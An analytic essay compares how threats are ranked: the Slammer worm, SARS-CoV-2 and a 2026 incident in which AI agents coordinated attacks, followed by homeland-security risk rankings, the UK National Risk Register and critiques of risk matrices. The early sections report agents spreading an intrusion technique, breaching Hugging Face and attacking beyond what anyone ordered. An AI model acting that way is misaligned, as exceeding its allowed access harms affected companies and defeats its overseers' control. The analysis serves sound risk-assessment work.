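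Going from one infection to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, Slammer would need a little over two minutes, while the virus would need between 40 and 120 days. Slammer actually took longer because its copies soon competed for network capacity and kept contacting already infected machines.

Doubling time measures how fast a threat spreads, but not how far it will spread. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines within minutes, while SARS-CoV-2 went on to infect billions of people. An analyst who used doubling time alone would rate the worm as far worse than the virus, so the comparison must also include the size of the attack surface. These two attributes interact in the same way as severity and spread did in the example of the two pathogen strains, so adding them is hard to justify.

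The AI incident has no real counterpart to either doubling time. OpenAI itself started the tens of thousands of agents. The group on the message board grew from one agent to about 1,200 in five days, doubling roughly every 12 hours on average. But much of this growth happened because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and every agent that joined was already running, so the growth was more like recruitment than reproduction.

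Techniques did spread between agents. According to Greenblatt, hundreds of agents were using a way into Hugging Face within hours of one agent discovering it, which an epidemiologist might reasonably model as contagion. A model that copied its own files to new computers and ran there would be much more like a worm, and its developer could no longer switch it off. OpenAI describes no such copying in its summary of the incident. The worm therefore ranks first on copying, the virus second and the AI agents last.

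### Proliferation of the ability

Slammer is the simplest case of the second sense, the spread of the ability to make or use the thing. The program was only 376 bytes long, and several groups had published its code by the time Moore and his colleagues wrote their first analysis. Anyone could have released it again, though each release would have had less effect as more administrators installed the patch.

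For AI, the best available measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't deactivate it or stop users from removing its safeguards. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines scores on many tests. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

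Epoch's margins of error are wide compared with the gap. Its interval is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model from the same month. The lag may also be longer than it looks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap on public tests almost doubles on private ones, which developers can't train their models to pass. If this applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four.

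The July incident involved computer attacks, so a measure of cyber skills is more relevant to it than a general index. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag persists, an open-weight model would match the July agents in January or February 2027. It could take somewhat longer, because the main model in the incident was unreleased and probably ahead of the closed models on the market. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

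This kind of proliferation also helped the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. An analyst who scores a shorter lag as purely dangerous would miss this benefit to defenders.

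The pandemic provides no measure of how easily people acquire the ability to make a virus, but a randomised trial provides some indirect evidence on whether AI spreads that ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) noted that language models already beat experts on written tests about laboratory work, but that hardly anyone had checked whether the models help people do the work. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were very short.

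Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the ordinary internet. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers registered their plans in advance and had the results judged independently. On the main measure, completing the core series of tasks, 5.2 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it, and the difference was not significant.

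Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, AI's true effect could be anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to nearly tripling it, by a rough calculation. The group with AI also did better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI models of the time didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

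The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and better ones have since appeared. The leading OpenAI model's score on Epoch's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026. Nobody can infer from that nine-point rise how many more novices would succeed, especially since the trial models' excellent scores on written tests did not lead to the expected gain in the lab.

The worm ranks first on this attribute, the AI agents second and the virus last. The virus's rank depends on a single trial with old models, and a new trial could change it.

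### The profiles in one table

Confidence in the table applies to each value as stated, so a lower bound can have a high confidence rating even when the true number is unknown.

| Attribute | Event | Value | Unit | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Virus | About 7.8 billion | People | Population estimates | High |
| Attack surface | Worm | At least 74,856 | Internet addresses | Moore and colleagues | High |
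| Attack surface | AI agents | Unknown; entered two companies and four outside accounts | None | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Low |
| Adaptation ratio | Virus | 0.6 to 2.1 | None | Public dates | Medium |
| Adaptation ratio | Worm | No change in the code | None | Moore and colleagues, Microsoft | High |
| Adaptation ratio | AI agents | Below 0.33 | None | OpenAI | Low |
| Copies spreading | Virus | About 2.5 to 7.5 | Days per doubling | Early estimates from China | Medium |
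| Copies spreading | Worm | 8.5 | Seconds per doubling | Moore and colleagues | High |
| Copies spreading | AI agents | No counterpart | None | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues | Medium |
| Ability spreading | Virus | 5.2 with AI, 6.6 without | Per cent of novices succeeding | Hong and colleagues | Low for current models |
| Ability spreading | Worm | Full code public | None | Moore and colleagues | High |
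| Ability spreading | AI agents | 4 in general, 6 to 7 for cyber tasks | Months behind closed models | Epoch AI | Medium |

The evidence is best for the worm on every attribute, because the worm was simple, its outbreak is over, and researchers happened to be recording traffic on unused parts of the internet when it struck. Confidence is lowest for the AI agents, which are the reason for the comparison.

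Only the adaptation ratio, which has no unit, can be expressed in the same terms for all three events. Doubling times apply to just two of them. To combine the rows, an analyst has to discard most of the numbers and keep only the order in which the events rank.

### Dominance and weights

With 3 for the worst event on each attribute and 1 for the mildest, the rankings give these codes:

| Attribute | Virus | Worm | AI agents |
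|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Adaptability | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Copies spreading | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ability spreading | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Sum** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

None of the three events is worse than another on every attribute. The virus is worst on attack surface, followed by the AI agents and then the worm. The agents are worst on adaptability, followed by the virus and then the worm. The worm is worst on both kinds of proliferation, with the virus second on copying and the agents second on the other kind.

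With equal weights, all three events tie at 8. The tie has no deep meaning, because the codes are only ordinal, but it makes the effect of the weights easy to see. If one attribute gets a weight of 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, the totals are:

| Attribute with the extra weight | Virus | Worm | AI agents | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Virus, AI agents, worm |
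| Adaptability | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | AI agents, virus, worm |
| Copies spreading | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Worm, virus, AI agents |
| Ability spreading | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Worm, AI agents, virus |

Each event comes first at least once and last at least once. For the virus and the AI agents, the condition is simple. Subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives:

AI agents − virus = (w_adaptability + w_ability) − (w_surface + w_copies)

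The agents rank as worse whenever adaptability and the spread of ability together have more than half the total weight. Somebody who worries mainly about defences going out of date will give them that much, but somebody who worries about how many people or machines a threat can infect will give them less.

The number of rows also affects the ranking. Ease of proliferation has two senses and takes up two of the four rows, so weighting the rows equally gives it half of the total weight. If an analyst averages the two senses and weights the three axes equally, the virus and the AI agents get 6.5 points each and the worm gets 5, which moves the worm from a tie for first place to last. Ranking attack surface by the number of machines affected would give the worm one more point and the agents one fewer, which would put the worm alone in first place in the four-row version.

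The four attributes describe how a threat spreads and how well it withstands a defence. They don't include deaths, so a ranking based on them can put Slammer ahead of COVID-19, even though the virus killed millions of people and the other two events have no confirmed deaths. The attributes are useful for choosing safeguards. The worm called for automatic filtering and faster patching, the virus for vaccines that developers can update quickly, and the agents for monitoring that works at the agents' speed.

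### One event per domain

All three events are famous because they were extreme, so they represent their domains poorly. Slammer was the fastest worm anyone had seen. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes, about 260 times as long as Slammer took. Viruses also differ in how easily they can be contained. Health authorities stopped the original SARS virus in 2003 after about 8,000 known cases, mostly by finding and isolating patients. If the comparison used SARS and Code Red instead of SARS-CoV-2 and Slammer, the virus would look much easier to contain and the worm would leave people some time to react.

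The AI incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, told the models to attack software and given them some tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. An agent with ordinary safeguards and a task it can finish may behave quite differently, and the incident can't show by how much.

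A single event also gives almost no information about frequency. Slammer showed that a worm can infect most of its targets in 10 minutes, and the July incident showed that agents can coordinate an attack that nobody ordered. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets also require a probability, but neither event shows how likely a similar one is next year. An analyst could start to estimate the probability of another AI incident by counting similar tests in which agents stayed inside their limits, but the companies that run those tests rarely publish the uneventful ones.

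## Ten homeland-security hazards on seventeen attributes

The virus, the worm and the AI agents tied under equal weights, and a small change in the weights could put any of them first. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can't leave such a comparison unresolved, because it has to divide its budget between hurricanes, epidemics and terrorist attacks. One option is to replace the formula with the judgment of people who have studied each hazard's full profile. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) profiles ten hazards for this purpose, including pandemic influenza, anthrax attacks and cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. Lundberg and Willis had already used the profiles in a ranking experiment with 26 members of the public in 2012, and published the results in 2016. None of the ten hazards is an AI system, although a later US assessment of global threats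 did include AI.

### Advice against a single number

Lundberg and Willis were following advice from the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The review distinguishes comparative risk analysis, which sets different risks side by side, from integrated risk analysis, which also converts them all to a common measure. It tells DHS not to attempt an integrated assessment of everything the department deals with.

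One reason was that terrorists choose their targets. Unlike a flood, an attacker may look for the least protected building, so the likelihood of a successful attack changes as defences change. Another reason was that some kinds of terrorist attack have never happened, whereas engineers can estimate flood risk from decades of river records. The social consequences of terrorism are also hard to analyse.

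The committee also found DHS staff relying on numbers they couldn't interpret. In one briefing, a high metal fence with barbed wire had a protection score of 71 and a six-foot wooden fence had 13. Nobody from DHS could say whether the ratio of 71 to 13 meant anything about how vulnerable a site was, but several charts in the briefing compared such scores.

The committee considered comparing safeguards more promising than comparing hazards. For example, trained epidemiologists and good laboratories help against both an anthrax attack and an influenza pandemic. An analyst can therefore ask which investment does the most good across several hazards without first deciding which hazard is worst.

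I think the advice is right about calculation.

It doesn't remove the need for weights, though, because anyone who splits a budget between hurricanes and bombs is weighing one against the other, explicitly or not.

### The five steps

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks in the late 1990s and early 2000s for environmental policy, where officials also had to compare very different dangers. It has five steps:

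1. Choose the risks to rank.
2. Choose the attributes that describe them.
3. Describe every risk on every attribute.
4. Recruit participants and have them rank the risks.
5. Analyse the rankings.

Willis, Tighe and colleagues (2018) explain in *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* that people who disagree about which risk is worst may be picturing different hazards, have different facts or care about different things. They reason that if everyone reads the same definitions and facts, any remaining disagreement should come from their values.

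For the first step, Lundberg and Willis chose four natural hazards (earthquakes, hurricanes, tornadoes and pandemic influenza), four kinds of terrorism (nuclear detonations, bombings, anthrax and cyber attacks) and two kinds of accident (toxic chemical releases and oil spills). Earlier studies with the method used 6 to 14 risks, because longer lists confuse participants. The ten hazards are varied but not representative, so one that comes last among them might not come last in a wider set.

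For the second step, they looked for papers and government documents that tried to cover everything people care about in a disaster. These yielded 41 attributes, many of which overlapped, so the researchers reduced them to 17. Five concern health, and seven concern economic, social and environmental damage. The other five describe the hazard itself, such as how far people can control their own exposure, and draw on psychological research into why some risks frighten people more than others.

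They then wrote definitions. For example, control is high if people get advance warning of a clearly visible event, and low if they can avoid the danger only by greatly changing how they live, such as by moving out of the city.

Some of the 17 attributes overlap on purpose. Deaths appear both as a yearly average and as the toll of the worst single event, so participants can decide how much a rare disaster matters compared with frequent small losses. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because it hides the same distinction. But anyone who weights all the attributes equally will count deaths twice. When Willis and colleagues adapted the method for DHS, they cut the list to seven attributes of consequence and three of uncertainty, partly to avoid double counting.

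### Where the estimates came from

Lundberg and Willis did their research in 2010 and early 2011, taking their estimates from 137 unclassified documents and datasets. They rounded each number to one significant digit and used the lowest and highest estimates they found as bounds. Where the evidence couldn't support a number, they used words such as "low" and "high". Outside experts on each hazard reviewed the results.

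The researchers used models for influenza because public health has improved since past pandemics, so the old death tolls may not apply. Cyber attacks on infrastructure had been so rare that the researchers relied on similar events, namely computer failures in mass transit and the Northeast Blackout of 2003. They left out cyber crime and espionage, which were already common.

| Attribute | Pandemic influenza | Anthrax attack | Cyber attack on infrastructure |
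|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 4,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Deaths in worst event | 300,000 to 2 million | 3,000 to 20,000 | 0 to 10 |
| More severe injuries or illnesses per year | 20,000 | 60 | 0 |
| Less severe injuries or illnesses per year | 2 million | 300 | 0 |
| Psychological damage | High | Moderate | Low |
| Economic damage per year, as printed | $4 billion | $7 billion | $50 billion |
| Economic damage in worst event | $70 billion to $200 billion | $300 million to $100 billion | $100 million to $10 billion |
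| Duration of economic damage | Months to years | Months | Days to weeks |
| Area of economic damage | Nation or world | Neighbourhood to city | Company to nation |
| Environmental damage | Low | Low | Low |
| People displaced per year | 0 | 20 to 6,000 | 0 |
| Disruption of government | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Origin | Natural | Human | Human |
| Individual control over exposure | Low | Low | Low to moderate |
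| Delay before health effects | Days | Days to weeks | None |
| Scientific understanding | High | High | Low to moderate |
| Combined uncertainty | Low | High | Moderate |

The 4,000 influenza deaths a year are an average over many years, most of which have no pandemic. If only the worst kind of pandemic occurred, that average would equal one pandemic killing 300,000 Americans every 75 years, or one killing 2 million every 500 years.

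A reader who commented on the article in 2015 thought the economic estimate for influenza was probably far too low. COVID-19 was a different disease, but it supports his view. It killed more than a million Americans, which is within the range for the worst influenza pandemic, and cost the US economy far more than $200 billion.

### Checking for dominance

The first twelve rows of the table describe consequences. Influenza is worse than cyber attack on eight of them and equal on three. Cyber attack is worse only on yearly economic damage, where its printed figure is more than twelve times that for influenza.

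That figure is almost certainly wrong, because cyber attacks couldn't cost $50 billion in an average year if the worst one costs at most $10 billion. The article's figures for bombings have the same problem, at $100 billion a year but at most $40 billion for the worst event. The article also lists chemical accidents at $300 billion a year, thirty times as much as hurricanes, yet its text names earthquakes and nuclear detonations as the hazards with the largest economic effects.

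The most likely explanation is that "billion" should be "million" for these three hazards. Cyber attacks would then cost $50 million a year, far less than influenza, and influenza would dominate them on consequences. Influenza still wouldn't dominate them on all seventeen attributes if poor scientific understanding and high uncertainty count as bad, because cyber attacks are worse on both.

The anthrax figure is also suspicious. Twenty deaths a year would fit a worst-case attack every 150 to 1,000 years, but $7 billion a year would require the most expensive attack in the table to happen about every 14 years.

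A different error affects the only dominance claim that Lundberg and Willis make themselves, that hurricanes equal or exceed tornadoes on every attribute. Their table has tornadoes displacing 30,000 to 200,000 people a year and hurricanes only 10,000 to 100,000. Someone may have swapped the two rows. Even with the correct displacement figures, the claim would be false if less control makes a hazard worse, because people have high control over their exposure to hurricanes and only moderate control over their exposure to tornadoes.

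Lundberg's dissertation, *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013), documents the estimates in technical appendices. Anyone reusing the economic or displacement figures should check them there first.

### Overlapping estimates

The ten hazards form 45 pairs. The ranges for yearly deaths overlap in 26 of these pairs, so the estimates clearly separate only 19. The worst-event ranges overlap in only 8 pairs. On that attribute, the range for influenza overlaps only with the range for a nuclear detonation, and the range for cyber attack doesn't overlap with any other.

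Lundberg and Willis conclude that the estimates are too imprecise to tell the hazards apart by numbers alone. For some terrorist hazards, the highest estimate is more than a thousand times the lowest. However, their ranges run from the lowest to the highest published estimate and are not confidence intervals. One outlying estimate can widen a range and create an overlap, while a little-studied hazard may have a narrow range because few estimates exist. The count of 26 is therefore a rough measure of the uncertainty.

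Overlap between bounds also matters less when one hazard is worse than another on many attributes, as influenza is worse than cyber attack. It matters a lot for nuclear terrorism, which has the widest bounds of the ten hazards. Participants in the experiment disagreed more about nuclear terrorism than about almost any other hazard.

### Three workshops

Lundberg and Willis held one workshop in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California, in autumn 2012. They recruited most of the 26 participants through online advertisements and paid each $100 for five to six hours.

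Participants first read a four-page summary of each hazard and individually ranked the ten from most to least concerning. They then ranked the attributes by importance, and the researchers used those answers to calculate a second hazard ranking for each person. Participants looked at where the calculated ranking differed from their own, thought about why, and ranked the hazards again. Next, each group discussed the hazards and agreed on a joint ranking. Finally, each participant made another individual ranking, which could differ from the group's.

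| Hazard | Rank by yearly deaths | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Final individual rankings, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuclear detonation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Bombings | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Chemical accidents | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
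| Oil spills | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthrax attacks | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cyber attacks | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Natural hazards took the first four places. DHS's own strategic review had listed six main drivers of risk, four related to terrorism and only one to natural disasters. The researchers thought this might point to a mismatch between the department and the public, but a sample of 26 paid volunteers from two cities can't show what the country thinks.

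All participants said they had considered at least ten attributes, and half said fifteen or more. Even so, ranking the hazards by yearly deaths alone comes close to their final ranking, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The other sixteen attributes mostly moved anthrax and nuclear detonations down and hurricanes up, and did not change which hazards came first and last.

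### What the agreement means

To measure agreement, the researchers correlated each participant's ranking with every other participant's in the same workshop and averaged the correlations. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about zero. The correlations also imply how many places typically separate two participants' rankings of the same hazard, which is about 4.1 for unrelated rankings of ten hazards.

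| Workshop | Agreement at first | Agreement at the end | Typical gap at first | Typical gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 3.4 places | 1.9 places |
| Group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 3.0 places | 2.8 places |
| Group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 3.8 places | 2.8 places |

Agreement rose in all three groups, but the rise in the second was small enough to be chance (p = 0.11). Within the second and third groups, two members' rankings of the same hazard still typically differed by nearly three places by the end of the day.

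People in a group may converge because they have learned the same facts or because they don't want to stand out. Lundberg and Willis looked for signs of pressure to conform. Asked how far the group had considered different views and encouraged everyone to speak, participants gave an average rating of 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. They rated the calculated ranking as a bigger influence on their final answers (4.2) than the group's ranking (3.9) or their own first ranking (3.5). The final rankings also followed the hazards' consequences at least as closely as the first ones had.

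The group's influence looks different in a regression that predicts each person's final ranking from the group's ranking (coefficient 0.66) and the person's own first ranking (0.36). The researchers stress that both contributed, but the group's ranking had nearly twice the weight. That is as consistent with conformity as with learning, and people who give in to social pressure don't always notice it. A better test would have some participants read the summaries and rank the hazards twice without discussion.

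The best evidence for learning is that the groups produced similar joint rankings, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.88, even though they met separately and couldn't have pressed each other to agree. The main exception is nuclear detonation, which they ranked third, first and sixth. Some participants argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others that someone eventually would.

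All three groups had read the same summaries, however. Their agreement suggests that people can absorb a set of summaries and weigh them in broadly similar ways, but not that the summaries are accurate. If the summaries had understated the danger of cyber attacks, careful readers in all three groups would have ranked cyber attacks too low.

The researchers also checked whether recent events or personal experience had distorted the rankings. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, and Santa Monica has far more earthquakes than Pittsburgh. They found no sign that either had the expected effect, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

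*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (Lundberg and Willis, 2019) later compared the deliberative method with a nationally representative survey that relied on quick, intuitive judgements. It found that the deliberative method produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. Better-informed rankings are expected, since workshop participants spend hours with the relevant facts. The finding on bias is more useful to DHS, but the two methods differed in several ways, including who took part, what they read and whether they talked to each other. The comparison therefore supports using the whole method over a quick survey, but doesn't show which part of the method improved the rankings.

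### Why the cyber ranking is out of date

Cyber attack ranked last because its summary listed no expected deaths, at most ten deaths in the worst case, and economic damage lasting days or weeks. Those estimates were based on what had happened by early 2011 and on what a transit failure or a blackout might suggest about future attacks.

In December 2015, the month the article appeared, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, the top of the article's range for the worst cyber attack on the United States. Attackers' tools have also improved since 2011, when there was no equivalent of the AI model that turned Firefox's published fixes into working attacks.

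The definition of the cyber hazard has also changed. Willis and colleagues split it into attacks on critical infrastructure networks, attacks on government networks and thefts of sensitive government data. The 2012 participants ranked only the attack on infrastructure, and a failed power grid has a very different profile from a theft of personnel files.

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how DHS also adapted the method to threats that cross the border, such as drugs, weapons and invasive species, to agree on which ones stood out from the rest. A ranking gives only an order, so it can't show which threats stand out or how much worse cyber attacks, ranked tenth, would have to become to move up. To find out where cyber attacks rank now, researchers would need to write new summaries and hold new workshops.

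## Government assessments in Britain and the United States

The UK government compares national hazards in its National Risk Register, which it first published in 2008 and revises every few years. The tenth edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of a classified assessment and covers 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, including pandemics, cyber attacks, floods and power cuts.

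### One scenario per risk

For each risk, the responsible UK department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that it still considers plausible, and officials score that scenario. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Every department follows the same rule because officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to an older official methodology released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

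In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the department represents each hazard by a single triplet instead of the whole list. The same hazard could end up in several different places depending on which triplet the department picks, because a more severe scenario gets a higher impact score but usually a lower likelihood score. The government had long treated a pandemic as one of the gravest risks, but the 2017 register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and emerging infectious diseases, and the scenario for the second involved up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 matched the second entry biologically, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, about 2,000 times as many as in the scenario.

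Officials then give the scenario a likelihood score from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance that it happens at least once in the next five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, and look only two years ahead because such threats change faster.

British government assessors score impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Most dimensions have several indicators. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) gives the bands for likelihood and for two example indicators of impact, deaths and economic cost.

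| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

### From seven impacts to one

A risk matrix has room for only one impact score, so officials have to combine the seven. When there were five dimensions, they took the average, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015). The 2025 edition mentions only that they combine the scores. The 2026 guide describes the overall impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which sounds closer to taking the highest score than to averaging.

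The rule for combining scores can change which disaster ranks as worse. Suppose one disaster scores 5 for deaths and 1 on the other four dimensions, while another scores 2 on all five. The averages are 1.8 and 2, so the second disaster ranks as slightly worse, although it kills at most 40 people and the first kills more than 1,000. If officials used the highest score instead, the first would get a 5 and the second a 2. But a disaster that is catastrophic on every dimension would then score no higher than one that is catastrophic on only one.

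Any rule that combines the scores also sets an exchange rate between lives and money, in Morton's sense. The death bands grow about fivefold at each step, but the cost bands grow tenfold. At the bottom of band 1, one death has the same score as a loss of £1 million. At the bottom of band 5, 1,001 deaths have the same score as £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. Treating equal scores as equally bad therefore makes each death count for ten times as much money in the largest disasters as in the smallest. This is probably a side effect of using round numbers for money, though someone could defend it on the grounds that very large disasters do extra damage to a society.

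### The cells for a pandemic and for cyber attacks

In the 2026 matrix of the UK's National Risk Register, a pandemic is in the top row for impact and the second-highest column for likelihood. The register groups cyber attacks on infrastructure into one entry, two rows lower in the same column. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the scores for the new digital scenarios.

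| Scenario | Chance | Period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5 years | 5, catastrophic |
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure (group) | 5–25% | 2 years | 3, moderate |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | 5–25% | 2 years | 3, moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | 5–25% | 2 years | 3, moderate |
| Cyber attack on police systems | 5–25% | 2 years | 3, moderate |
| Digital outage without an attacker | 1% to over 25% | 5 years | Moderate to catastrophic |

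Infosecurity Magazine also gives figures of up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties for the attack on data infrastructure. These are the upper limits of band 3 rather than forecasts of the attack's toll.

The grouped entry hides some variation. To protect sensitive information, officials plot several attack scenarios as one point, which the 2025 edition describes as the average of their scores. A group containing one catastrophic attack and one minor attack would appear as moderate, so someone planning for the worst attack would learn very little from that point.

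On the matrix, a pandemic dominates every cyber attack in the table, because it has the same likelihood score and a higher impact score. But the likelihoods cover two years for cyber attacks and five for a pandemic. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 5–25 per cent chance over two years is a chance of about 12–51 per cent over five. A cyber attack could therefore be considerably more likely than a pandemic with the same likelihood score, in which case the pandemic would no longer dominate it. The two-year period is sensible for forecasting attacks, but the UK government also intends the shared scale to allow "like-for-like comparison", and officials would have to convert the likelihoods to a common period to make one.

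The 2026 guide calls the pandemic's 5–25 per cent chance a "high" likelihood, but the same range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. Both labels make sense in context, since every risk in the register is fairly unlikely, but a reader who sees only the words could draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Where AI appears

AI is not on the matrix because the government plots only acute risks there, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response. It treats AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or people's way of life, as it does climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) describes how 26 such risks, including AI, might develop and affect other parts of society. It does not score them for likelihood or impact, because the government thinks such estimates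 work less well for long-running problems.

AI can still affect the scores of other risks. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, interact with and worsen the acute events that those departments are responsible for. The UK government notes that AI can automate a cyber attack and reduce the skill it requires. The 2026 edition doesn't show how many points, if any, this added to a score.

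In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition of the risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) answered for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The edition published in July kept that classification.

"Chronic" is a reasonable label for AI's slow effects on public debate or the economy, but it doesn't fit an event like the attack on Hugging Face, most of which took place in the week before the 2026 register came out. The attack was a discrete event that two companies had to treat as an emergency. It killed nobody and was too small for a national register, but a larger attack of the same kind would be acute by the government's definition.

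The government may have a better reason for leaving such a scenario out. Its older methodology let officials hold back a risk when they had too little evidence to assess it. That would be an honest explanation for AI, and it would mean something different from "chronic". But a lack of precedent doesn't by itself prevent the government from scoring a risk, since it scores a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified. Other pandemics give it a rough idea of frequency and severity, whereas it would have to rely much more on judgement to score loss of control.

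### Cox's results on risk matrices

In 2008 Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which organisations had widely adopted, partly because national and international standards encouraged their use. He found little research on whether they improved decisions. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that hazards of very different sizes can fall into the same cell.

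The pandemic's cell covers an especially wide range of risks because its impact band has no upper limit. Judged by deaths alone, the cell would include both a 6 per cent chance of 1,001 deaths and a 24 per cent chance of 200,000. The first risk amounts to about 60 expected deaths and the second to 48,000, about 800 times as many.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Both risks in this example are imaginary, and deaths are their only impact.

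| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | 1,000 | 49 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5.1% | 201 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Risk A has nearly five times the expected deaths of risk B. But B's chance is just above the 5 per cent boundary, so it gets a higher likelihood score, and both risks get the same impact score. The scores therefore rank B above A. Changing the weights or recolouring the cells can't put A first, because converting the percentages and deaths into bands removed the information needed to do so.

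Eight to Late (2009), a blog that goes through Cox's proof, points out that errors like this can occur even when likelihood and impact are unrelated. If the more severe risks are also the less likely ones, a matrix can do worse than chance. Cox gave an example in which probability and severity are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The matrix has four cells, with boundaries at 0.5, and rates a risk low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if only one is.

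A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a probability of 0.35 has a size of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the matrix rates it low because both values are below 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.65 is rated medium, although its size is only 0.065. Among all risks whose severity and probability add up to 0.75, those rated low have sizes between 0.125 and 0.141, and those rated medium are smaller than 0.125. Someone who used the ratings to decide whether a low-rated or a medium-rated risk on this line was larger would always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

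Real hazards often partly follow this pattern (small floods, for example, are common and huge ones are rare), but they seldom lie on a perfect line. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's warning using data on infections from tainted blood transfusions, where the more severe harms were also less frequent. They confirmed the problem but found it had limited practical effect in their data, and advised people to keep using matrices with care.

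The British register doesn't look like Cox's worst case either. In the 2025 matrix, entries with impact scores of 2, 3 and 4 have average likelihood scores of 2.7, 3.0 and 2.9, so likelihood doesn't fall as impact rises across these rows. Only ten entries have other impact scores.

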